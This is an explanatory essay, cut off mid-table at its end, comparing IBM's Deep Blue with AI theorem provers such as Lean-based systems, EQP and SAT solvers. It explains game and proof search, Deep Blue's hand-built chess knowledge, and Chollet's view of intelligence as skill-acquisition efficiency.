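# Deep Blue as a precedent, and whether AI theorem provers count as general reasoners

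## The question, and how game search and proof search work

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Experts had hand-coded most of its chess knowledge, and it could only play chess. Few people now treat the match as evidence about general intelligence. Computers can now also prove theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code. Does the low opinion of Deep Blue as a reasoner also apply to such models, or is proving a theorem a different kind of achievement from winning at chess?

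In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explained why the chess result meant so little. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and their skill is decent evidence about the rest of their mind. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. The assumption at the time was that a chess machine would need all of them, but it turned out to need none. Researchers had learned how to build a chess player, and in Chollet's account neither that knowledge nor the machine could be applied beyond similar board games.

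Chollet concludes that no single skill, in chess or anything else, demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless it is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. Taken without qualification, that includes theorem proving. The writer Pamela McCorduck recorded an old complaint from the other side, that whenever a computer does something clever, many critics say it was not thinking. Chollet replies that people who make this complaint confuse the engineers' intelligence with the program they produced. Whether his reply works for theorem provers depends on how much of the engineers' expertise is built into them, whether their searching amounts to reasoning, and whether skill at proof carries over to other tasks.

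### Searching a game

A chess program chooses a move by tree search, which means exploring possible sequences of moves as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply is a branch off that move. Games last too long for a program to follow every line to checkmate, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without searching further.

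Suppose White has three moves and Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function gives White's advantage in pawns.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −2 | not examined | −2 or lower |
| C | +2 | +4 | +2 |

Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White plays C, which has the highest minimum, +2. This rule is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program works from the scored positions back up to the root, taking the maximum wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is.

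The empty cell in row B is an alpha-beta cut-off. When the program reaches B, it has already found that A guarantees +1. Black's first reply to B brings White down to −2. If the second reply led to +9, Black would not play it, and if it led to −5, B would be worse still. White prefers A in either case, so the program can skip the second reply without changing its decision. In a larger tree, with 36 moves available at every turn, a search four moves deep (two by each side) has about 1.7 million final positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, alpha-beta needs fewer than 3,000 of them.

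Very little of this search method is specific to chess. The rules of the game determine the branches, and the evaluation function scores the positions. Deep Blue's experts put much of their chess knowledge into that function, whereas the later program AlphaZero, which used another form of tree search, learned its evaluation through self-play, meaning training on games against itself.

### Searching for a proof

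A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most relevant one here is Lean. A user, human or machine, gives Lean a statement to prove, called a goal, and then applies steps called tactics. Each tactic either proves the goal or replaces it with subgoals that together imply it.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) works through a small example, the claim that adding the same whole number to both sides of an inequality preserves it (if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k).

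```
n + k ≤ m + k     (assuming n ≤ m)
└─ tactic: induction on k
   ├─ subgoal 1:  n + 0 ≤ m + 0
   │  └─ the assumption n ≤ m closes it
   └─ subgoal 2:  if n + k ≤ m + k, then n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1
      └─ tactic: rewrite, using "a + 1 ≤ b + 1 exactly when a ≤ b"
         └─ new goal:  n + k ≤ m + k
            └─ the "if" part of subgoal 2 closes it
```

Induction splits the claim into a starting case, k = 0, and a rule for getting from any k to the next. The prover must prove both. If it closed subgoal 1 but got stuck on subgoal 2, it would have proved the claim only for k = 0.

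The tree above shows only the successful line. During a search, each goal usually has several candidate tactics, and only one needs to work, but a tactic works only if every subgoal it creates can be proved. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives an example with four subgoals. To prove that n × m = 0 exactly when n or m is zero, a prover can split each number into two cases, "zero" and "one more than something", and must then prove all four combinations. Computer scientists call this structure an AND/OR tree, with OR at the goals and AND at the tactics.

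The proof search tree is more like the chess tree than it looks. If a goal is worth 1 when the prover can close it and 0 when it cannot, then a tactic is worth the minimum over its subgoals, and a goal is worth the maximum over its tactics. This is minimax, as Lample and colleagues point out. It is as if an opponent responded to each tactic by picking the subgoal that the prover has to prove.

Kripner and colleagues distinguish provers that work through this tree one tactic at a time, checking the remaining goals after each, from those that write an entire proof before submitting it to Lean. In the second kind, the exploration of the tree isn't visible, and the program has to keep track of the open goals itself.

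### The verdict

Just as the rules of chess determine who has won, Lean's kernel determines whether a formal proof is correct. The kernel is a small program that checks the finished proof against the statement. Its check is the one that matters because tactics can go wrong. When Kripner and colleagues ran their prover through a tool that did not use the kernel for its checks, the tool accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the prover.

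Game search and proof search both have exact rules and results that can be checked without a human judge. Checking a proof also takes little computation. Leonardo de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a new kernel called con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathlib already held more than 220,000 proofs in 2025. A program can therefore make a huge number of attempts at a theorem and find out whether each one succeeded without a mathematician's help.

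A kernel's verdict can be wrong, because kernels are software and can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that could have let false proofs through. They responded by adding more kernels, reasoning that if one accepted a false proof, the others would probably reject it. Con-leche also comes with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Its creator, Joachim Breitner, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people turned to it when they rushed to check the Riemann proof. Lean-checked results also have a good track record. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, the three papers since retracted all lacked Lean code. Aaronson knew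 of no AI result with a Lean certificate that anyone had needed to retract.

A more lasting limit is that the kernel checks only the formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. The kernel's check of the Lean proof therefore does not establish whether the written proof is correct. Chess has no such gap because the game is fully defined by the position on the board.

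### Where proof is unlike chess

The largest difference is in the moves. A chess position typically has thirty-odd legal moves, and a program can list them. A Lean goal has no such list, because a tactic can contain any formula. To prove 2 ≤ 5, for instance, a prover may choose a number x and show that 2 ≤ x and x ≤ 5. Lean accepts any whole number as x. If the prover picks 7, it can prove the first subgoal at once but not the second, 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

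That example also shows a second difference. A second-rate chess move often leaves a playable game, and exploring it yields some information. Lample and colleagues found that provers frequently produce false subgoals, which cannot be proved, and waste a good part of their search on them. Proof search also has no opponent to narrow the possibilities. A chess player has to deal only with the reply the opponent actually makes, and a chess search can concentrate on likely replies, but a proof is incomplete until every subgoal is proved.

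A prover may also invent a lemma, an intermediate claim that appears nowhere in the theorem, and prove that first. *Bourbaki* (2025), which describes a prover that generates its own subgoals, notes that Lean tactics can introduce such claims, as well as auxiliary definitions, in the middle of a proof. Sometimes a prover has little choice but to introduce a new claim. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square (1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Direct induction on this claim gets stuck, because knowing that one sum is a square does not show that adding the next odd number gives another square. The proof works once someone guesses the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n². The original statement does not mention n², and no list of legal moves includes it. Much of the case for treating proof as more than a harder board game rests on steps like this, although a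 program could in principle also find n² by trying a great many formulas.

### Where the steps and the scores come from

A prover cannot list all its possible moves, so current systems use a neural network to propose moves. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. During training, the network is shown examples, and its weights are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, and they are hard to work out from the weights.

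A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. It can produce new text by predicting one piece after another, and that text can be a Lean tactic, an entire Lean proof or an essay. Some developers train a model mainly on proofs, which makes it a specialised prover. Developers train a general-purpose model for many kinds of task, including mathematics.

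Neural networks can also serve as evaluation functions. Lample and colleagues' prover uses one model to suggest tactics and another to estimate the probability that a goal is provable. To score a tactic, the program multiplies the estimates for its subgoals. Two subgoals at 0.8 each give 0.64, and four give about 0.41, so the search tends to avoid tactics that leave many subgoals. Multiplying treats the subgoals as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead score each open goal by a language model's estimate of how much money it will cost to prove. A tactic's cost is the sum of its subgoals' costs, and a goal's cost is that of its cheapest known option. The program corrects its estimates as the actual costs become known.

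In reinforcement learning, a system in some state takes an action and sooner or later receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In chess the reward is the result of the game. For a prover it can be as simple as the one in *Bourbaki*, 1 for solving the goal and 0 otherwise, which is why a fast, reliable checker matters so much. Lample and colleagues first trained their system on human proofs in Metamath, a simpler proof assistant, and it proved 65.4% of a set of theorems whose proofs it had not seen. After further training on its own attempts at those theorems, still without human proofs of them, it proved 82.6%. Because the system had trained on these same theorems, the gain is weaker evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

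### Three things people mean by "general"

Arguments about whether provers are "general" often go wrong because the word covers three different properties.

Breadth is the range of different tasks that one trained system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats it as a matter of degree, which seems right, since there are many levels of breadth between a chess computer and a person. Generality of method is the range of fields in which the same training procedure works when someone uses it to train a new system for each field. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

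A system can have one of these and lack another. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, to his knowledge, AlphaZero had not been used outside board games. DeepMind, the company behind it, later adapted it into AlphaTensor, which finds ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. As Chen and Jiang (2026) describe it in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, the state encodes the matrix problem, each action is one multiplication, and the reward favours using few of them. This adaptation is good evidence for generality of method but no evidence of breadth, because the trained AlphaTensor cannot play chess and the trained AlphaZero cannot multiply matrices.

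Transfer is the easiest of the three to assume without checking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale of generality whose lowest level is an agent that masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its capabilities even to closely related domains. Both parts of that description are true of Deep Blue, so they need not be distinguished in its case. But a general-purpose model can have breadth without transfer. It may prove theorems and also draft contracts only because its developers trained it on both. Evidence of transfer would require comparing the same model's performance on a non-mathematical task before and after training on proofs.

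## How Deep Blue worked and where its chess knowledge came from

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University and took to IBM in 1989. Hsu designed its chess chip. Murray Campbell, the strongest chess player among the engineers, was responsible for its chess knowledge, and Joe Hoane did much of the programming. Kasparov beat the first version 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. A rebuilt Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

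### Three layers of search

The 1997 version of Deep Blue combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 custom chess chips, 16 for each processor (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Each chip could generate moves, search a short way ahead and evaluate the positions it reached, at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu (1999) estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position.

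Deep Blue divided its search by depth, which is measured in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. In Hsu's example of a 12-ply search, one processor, the master, searches the first four plies. Even with alpha-beta cut-offs, this multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then search those positions for another four plies, which multiplies the number by about a thousand again. The chips search the last four plies and evaluate the results. The processors handled less than 1% of the positions but about two thirds of the depth. This suited the team because they could rewrite the processors' software at any time, while the chips' search was largely fixed.

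Deep Blue's 480 chips could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, but in the 1997 match they averaged 126 million on searches longer than a minute. Splitting a search among many chips also wastes effort, because alpha-beta relies on the results of earlier branches to skip parts of later ones. Campbell and his co-authors put the full machine's efficiency at 8% to 12%, so the 480 chips did the work of about 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.

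With three minutes for a move, Deep Blue searched to an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each player. A full-width search covers every legal move down to that depth, apart from alpha-beta cut-offs. At its average speed, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes.

### Searching further along forcing lines

A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position by stopping in the middle of an exchange. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a pawn, the score will include the extra pawn even if the opponent can take the queen next. Chess programs deal with this through quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position settles down. Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies. Quiescence search usually makes the search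 two to four times bigger, whereas four extra plies can make it a thousand times bigger.

Deep Blue's team wanted the machine to search forcing lines more deeply. Strong players can calculate very far ahead when each move leaves the opponent only one or two sensible replies. The team had learned this from Mike Valvo, who beat Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in a correspondence match by looking much deeper than the machine did. The obvious remedy, adding two plies to the search for every forcing move and forced reply, would make the search practically endless because chess has so many of these pairs.

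Under the team's solution, which they called dual credit, the program keeps a separate credit total for each player and adds to it, in units of a quarter of a ply, when that player's move looks forced. It searches a line of play more deeply only when one of the totals exceeds 2. Suppose that one forced move adds 1.75 plies to White's total, which is too little for an extension. If a later move in the same line adds another 0.75, White's total reaches 2.5. The program rounds the excess of 0.5 up to a whole ply, searches one ply deeper and subtracts 1 from White's total, leaving 1.5. It also subtracts 1 from Black's total, or sets it to zero if it is less than 1. If White's total had reached 3.25, the extension would have been two plies.

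An isolated forced move therefore doesn't deepen the search, but a series of them deepens it a lot. Each player has a separate account because both players' moves can seem forced when both are playing their best. A shared account would fill so quickly that the search would grow out of control again.

Some of the rules for awarding credit would make sense in many board games. A move earned credit if it was much better than every alternative or was the only legal one. The program could also detect a threat by letting one side skip a turn and checking whether that side then quickly lost something. Other rules were specific to chess, such as treating the advance of a passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns in its way) as a forcing move. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell points out that deciding where to search more deeply takes chess knowledge too,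 so search and knowledge are hard to separate.

These extensions typically reduced the depth of the full-width search by two plies, from roughly 14 to 12, but they let the machine follow forcing lines to about 40 plies. Campbell and his co-authors give an example from the second game of 1997, just before Deep Blue's 37th move. On a smaller version of the machine, a nominal 12-ply search of that position reached an estimated 29 to 39 plies along its longest lines.

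Deep Blue's next move in that game, a quiet bishop move, became the most famous of the match. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that Kasparov thought only the world's top players could find it and suggested humans might have been choosing the machine's moves. In their explanation, a more obvious queen move would have won material but given Kasparov good play in return. After about 15 minutes, the search had gone deep enough to show this, and the evaluation function had scored the trade-off correctly.

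### How the machine scored a position

Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a long sum. The chip could recognise about 8,000 patterns, each with a value, and it added up the values of those on the board. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others were elaborate. For example, before a player had castled (a special move that shelters the king behind its pawns), the chip calculated how safe the king would be on each side of the board and in the centre. It then combined the three results according to how easy it would be to castle and how safe each destination was.

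The patterns were built into the chip's circuits, so the team could not add one without making a new chip. But the team could change the patterns' values in software, and did so between games in 1997. The chip had 8,150 settable parameters, made up of 54 single values in registers and 8,096 entries in lookup tables. The parameters slightly outnumbered the patterns, partly because some entries were for impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own side's first row.

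Campbell and his co-authors describe one pair of tables in detail, called "rooks on files". A file is a column of the board. Rooks move along rows and columns, so a rook is usually stronger on a file with no pawns in its way. The chip scanned the board one file at a time and checked five things for each player:

| What the chip checked | Possible results | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy pawns on the file | None, or at least one | 2 |
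| Obstacles to the rook | Four types, depending on which enemy pieces block the file, guard its far end or protect a pawn on it | 4 |
| The player's own pawns on the file | None, or at least one | 2 |
| The player's rooks on the file that are not behind their own pawns | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Distance from the centre | Outermost pair of files, next pair, next pair, or central pair | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the table had one entry for each. White and Black had separate tables, so this one topic accounted for 384 of the 8,096 entries.

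Each entry contained a base value and two codes for adjusting the score for king safety. Suppose White has a rook on a central file with no pawns and can safely advance it to the far end. If the entry for this combination has a base value of 20 points, where 100 points equal a pawn, the chip adds 20 to White's score. If the file is also next to Black's king and the players have castled on opposite sides, one of the codes selects a multiplier of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. A multiplier of 1.5 adds another 30 points to the king-safety calculation. The chip then scales the king-safety total according to how many pieces are left, so that it counts fully in a crowded position and almost nothing in an endgame.

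Someone had to decide that all of this mattered in chess, and how much. Campbell recalls that the team chose its first weights "off the top of our head", helped by their experience with Deep Thought. In 1996 the chip could recognise some patterns that the team did not know how to use, so they gave those patterns no value.

### What Joel Benjamin added

The 1996 match was level after four games. Kasparov then won the last two, and Hsu concluded that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, the team prioritized fitting as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chip over speed. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. The team added many of the new ones to address specific problems in the 1996 games or in test games against Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster. Benjamin had beaten a small version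 of Deep Blue 2–0 before the first match, which helped convince the team to hire him.

Benjamin worked on the project full-time from August 1996. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu says that Benjamin played "take-back chess" against the machine every day, retracting moves and trying others until he found where it went wrong. Benjamin sent Campbell notes on every suspicious move, including moves the machine had considered but not played. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the evaluation, the search or Benjamin's own judgement. Campbell called this work slow and painful, and said it took up most of his time.

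One of Benjamin's findings can be traced from his notes to the match. The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) quotes him on a fault in how Deep Blue handled its rooks. When it could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it always did so too early. A good player often waits, because the rook is already well placed and the opponent has to keep guarding against the exchange. Benjamin said the machine should get credit for the rook before the file was open.

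Hsu had never seen this idea in a chess book. He added it to the new chip as a rule that a pawn able to capture an enemy pawn only partly blocks the rook behind it, so the rook gets about half the value it would have on an open file. According to Campbell and his co-authors, this feature was critically important in the second game of 1997. Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a file that was still closed, and Kasparov had to spend the game guarding against the file being opened.

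That is a very direct case of hand-coded expertise. Hoane had to turn Benjamin's observations into code, and he described the difficulty as one of "articulation". Campbell remembered the grandmasters struggling to put their intuitions into terms that anyone could program.

### Opening books and endgame databases

The team gave Deep Blue several other stores of chess knowledge. Its opening book was a list of about 4,000 early positions with moves to play in them. Benjamin wrote most of it, and the grandmasters Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas helped him for the last two months. They favoured the kinds of position that Deep Blue played well, and the machine checked every entry overnight. They also prepared lines for Kasparov, none of which came up in the match.

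When a position was not in the opening book, the program used what the team called the extended book, built automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. Each move played from a position in those games received a bonus or a penalty. A move scored better if many players or strong players had chosen it, if it had been played recently, or if it had led to good results. The formula also used the exclamation and question marks that commentators attach to good and bad moves.

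Suppose the extended book gives the move d4 a bonus of 10 points, or a tenth of a pawn. If the search scores d4 at 25 and the best alternative at 32, the bonus raises d4 to 35 and Deep Blue plays it. If the alternative scores 40, Deep Blue plays that instead. A bonus this small therefore matters only when the search scores the moves nearly equally. Bonuses could be as large as half a pawn, however, and when one move's bonus was far above the others, Deep Blue could play it without searching at all. In the second game of 1997, it took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight from the extended book without searching.

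The team also hoped Deep Blue could recognise when a position resembled one from an old grandmaster game and apply the same reasoning, so they adapted Flash, a program that finds similarities between genetic patterns. They abandoned the idea because a difference on a single square can change everything, and they could not define what made two positions similar.

Deep Blue also had endgame databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. They stored one bit per position, recording whether the player was losing. They count as domain input because people put them into the machine, but they were calculated exhaustively from the rules rather than drawn from expert judgement, as the opening book was. They mattered little in the match. Only the fourth game came close to needing them, and the chips had enough built-in endgame patterns to handle it.

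### Two uses of automatic tuning

The team set most of the weights by hand, but Campbell and his co-authors describe two exceptions. One was a tool for finding features that contributed little. It repeatedly adjusted the weights of selected features in small steps and kept the changes that helped. If a weight never settled on a value, the feature probably needed more context to be useful, and a person examined it. The tool flagged piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files, all of which the team then redesigned. Hsu similarly recalls that automatic tuning hinted that something was wrong, and people worked out what new concept was missing.

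The other tool adjusted the weights for pawn shelter, the protection that pawns give their king. It used comparison training, which Tesauro introduced in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* and tested on backgammon. In this method, a system learns to predict which of two alternatives an expert would prefer. Applying it to Deep Blue showed that the hand-set weights for pawn shelter were systematically too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and his co-authors say there is some evidence that this improved the machine's play.

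On one of the few topics where the team tested their hand-set weights against a learning method, the weights were wrong. That suggests there were other errors, and the team agreed that their tuning was "far from complete". But the learning was narrow. The pawn-shelter tables made up less than a tenth of the table entries, people had chosen the features in advance, and the method learns from experts' preferences.

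The result was also not a complete success. Hsu remembers that shortly before the match a tuning process, possibly the same one, led the team to raise all the king-safety terms so far that the scores hit a ceiling. The machine could then no longer distinguish a very unsafe king from an extremely unsafe one. He blames this for Deep Blue's odd pawn move in front of its own king in the first game, which it lost.

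High king-safety values looked much better in the last game. Deep Blue had given up a knight for a pawn, a loss of about two pawns, in return for an attack. Hsu recalls that its evaluation put the attack at about three pawns, so it scored itself one pawn ahead. Commercial programs of the time tended to win back a pawn in such positions and let the attack fade. Hsu thinks even the 1996 Deep Blue would have lost from there.

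### "Brute force" and "expert-built"

People often describe Deep Blue as a triumph of brute force, and at first its builders encouraged this view. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a Scientific American interview three weeks after the 1996 match, the project's manager, C.J. Tan, said that the chess project was "not AI" and that chess programs had improved once people treated the game as a matter of computation. Hoane added that techniques for imitating human judgement had "failed miserably". But after the 1997 match Tan said, "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster."

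How the team spent their time supports the later account. They more than doubled the number of chips between the matches, but spent the vast majority of their effort designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. They left the inefficient parallel search almost untouched. Hsu believed more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

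This does not prove that chess knowledge decided the match, since the 1997 machine had both more speed and more knowledge than its predecessor. A hardware bug in early 1997 allowed a cleaner comparison. It slowed a single chip to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC. The team played the chip against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Since the chip had no speed advantage, its evaluation function probably explains much of the result, though its search also differed from its opponents'. Ten games is also a small sample, and Hsu warned that results against those programs were weak evidence of strength against people, because the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses.

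Other evidence suggests that chess knowledge was less important. Campbell said that the program could contain "horrendous errors" and still play reasonable chess because the search made up for them. By 2005, ordinary chess programs could reproduce nearly all of Deep Blue's moves if given enough time, and Hsu doubted whether a machine needed so much chess knowledge to beat Kasparov. Some later programs had used deep search to get good results against top players without that much knowledge. Deep Blue may have needed its chess knowledge in 1997 even if winning at chess does not generally require it.

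"Expert-built" is the better label of the two, as long as "expert" covers more than grandmasters. Hsu, who designed the chip, gave a talk called *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, and admitted in a footnote that he had known "close to nothing". The machine combined grandmasters' observations, engineers' ideas about search, a large collection of other people's games and some exhaustive calculation, nearly all of which people had selected for chess.

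The rules of chess were also built into the circuits. Campbell said that if someone slightly changed the way a pawn moves, a grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue would stop working until people reprogrammed it, and they might have to build new hardware.

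## The view that theorem provers are narrow, as Deep Blue was

The simplest reason to rate Deep Blue's intelligence low is that it could only play chess. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave this reason shortly after the match, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). The machine could win a game, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards. McDermott took the essence of intelligence to be breadth, the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations, and by that standard he rated Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. He rejected the more popular complaint that it searched "blindly".

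McDermott also wrote, in a parenthesis, that the Argonne National Laboratory program that proved a new theorem in 1996 had got better through many small improvements, as chess programs had. He was describing how AI advances, and he did not call the prover narrow. But his argument about Deep Blue's narrowness also applies to the prover, because it could not discuss its theorem, just as Deep Blue could not discuss its game.

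### EQP and the Robbins problem

The theorem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to generate all of it. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, writes them with + for "or" and n for "not":

```
x + y = y + x                        (order does not matter)
(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)            (grouping does not matter)
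n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x     (Huntington's equation)
```

Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third one:

```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x        (Robbins's equation)
```

Neither of them could prove it. The logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to his students, and it stayed open until October 1996, when William McCune's program EQP ("equational prover") solved it.

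EQP is a classical prover that works only with equations. Its basic step is to replace one side of an equation with the other. Suppose it has Robbins's equation and also x + x = x. Setting y equal to x in Robbins's equation, so that x + y becomes x + x, gives n(n(x + x) + n(x + n(x))) = x. Replacing x + x with x then gives n(n(x) + n(x + n(x))) = x. The program finds such steps by matching symbols. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, points out that a person might be happier thinking of + as "or", but that this is unnecessary, since the rules allow only the properties in the equations.

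Adding assumptions to Robbins's three equations, such as x + x = x, turned out to be useful. Obermiller (1997), in a profile of the Argonne mathematician Larry Wos, reports that Wos suggested this equation to a colleague, Steve Winker. When Winker asked what mathematics he would learn from it, Wos said none, but that a gambler would find it very informative. Winker eventually proved by hand that Robbins's conjecture holds if every algebra satisfying the three equations contains two elements, C and D, for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP therefore had much less to prove. McCune gave it the assumption that no such pair exists, and it searched for a contradiction.

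The difficulty is that every new equation can combine with all the earlier ones, so the program soon drowns in true but useless conclusions. McCune had to choose settings that would hold the search back without cutting off the proof. These were the main ones in the successful run:

| Setting | What it did | Why it was a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight of 70 | Discarded every equation with more than 70 symbols | The proof might need a longer equation |
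| Selection ratio of 1 | Chose equations to combine by shortness and by age, in equal measure | Short equations are often useful, but a needed one may be long and have to wait |
| Restricted matching | Tried only the simplest ways of matching two expressions when order and grouping do not matter | It can block every route to a proof |

The restriction on matching could reduce the number of conclusions from a single pair of equations from millions to tens, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robbins equation*, which was adapted from one by McCune. McCune ran fourteen searches lasting several days each, using about five weeks of processor time. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and the proof was only fifteen lines long. McCune said that this was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (quoted in Marciszewski 1997,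 *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*). He watched the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again. In later searches, EQP also derived Huntington's equation without using Winker's result.

Some people did describe this as reasoning. The New York Times put the story on its front page under a headline about "reasoning power", a phrase Wos also used. Wos thought the proof was far more important than beating chess masters. The US Department of Energy called EQP a "general-purpose program", but it was contrasting EQP with software written to attack one particular theorem. McCune wrote in the *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* (1997) that EQP was "not really meant for wide and general use", though it might be ideal for a problem about lattices, a family of algebraic structures.

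EQP was still broader than Deep Blue, which could not have played draughts, because it could attempt any problem stated in equations. But a person had to state the problem, choose the settings and notice when a search was going badly, and solving one problem did not make EQP better at the next. Wos himself doubted that a machine like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be built soon. He expected automated reasoning to deliver more than artificial intelligence because it was not designed to imitate the human mind. Mathematicians who studied EQP's proofs gained little insight into why the theorem is true.

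The comparison with chess predates EQP's success. Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, likened algorithms that settle questions in school geometry by pure calculation to chess endgame databases, which give the result of a position but no hint of a plan. He valued proofs mainly for ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere, and he thought calculation supplied none.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

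A later result supports the same point on a much larger scale. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has all three numbers in the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such colouring exists. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but those up to 7,825 cannot.

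They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple gets two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, the conditions are that at least one is red and at least one is blue. The solver tries a colour and follows the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver can rule out every colouring that includes those choices, so it does not have to check all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings one by one.

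The researchers split the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. With the standard settings for choosing which number to colour next, they estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours of processor time. After they tuned those settings by hand, it took about 35,000. The full proof was almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues described proofs of this type as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

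In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot take either colour. But the researchers know of no short argument for why those four numbers must be coloured this way. They learned it from the computation, and they left open whether there is a proof that a person could read.

SAT solvers aren't narrow in quite the way Deep Blue was. Engineers use them to check computer hardware, and a huge range of problems can be translated into true-or-false conditions. People translated the Pythagorean triples problem with a 19-line program, and much of the solvers' breadth comes from this human work. If a solver with no representation of numbers can settle an open question in mathematics, then settling one does not by itself show general reasoning.

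### How to buy a skill

By McDermott's standard, an engineer could combine a chess program, a prover and a translation program and call the result broad. Chollet avoids this problem by asking how a system acquired its skills. He argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing in the knowledge or by supplying more training data. His example is a program with a table that stores situations along with a good response to each. Faced with a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one. If its developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, the program will eventually play well, but it will be no better at handling situations unlike those examples.

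Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the score is roughly:

```
skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)
```

The overall measure is an average over a range of tasks, weighted toward the tasks people value. The table below describes its components in words and applies them to Deep Blue and to a prover that learns from proofs.

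| Component | Meaning | Deep Blue | A learned, specialised prover |
|---|---|---|---|
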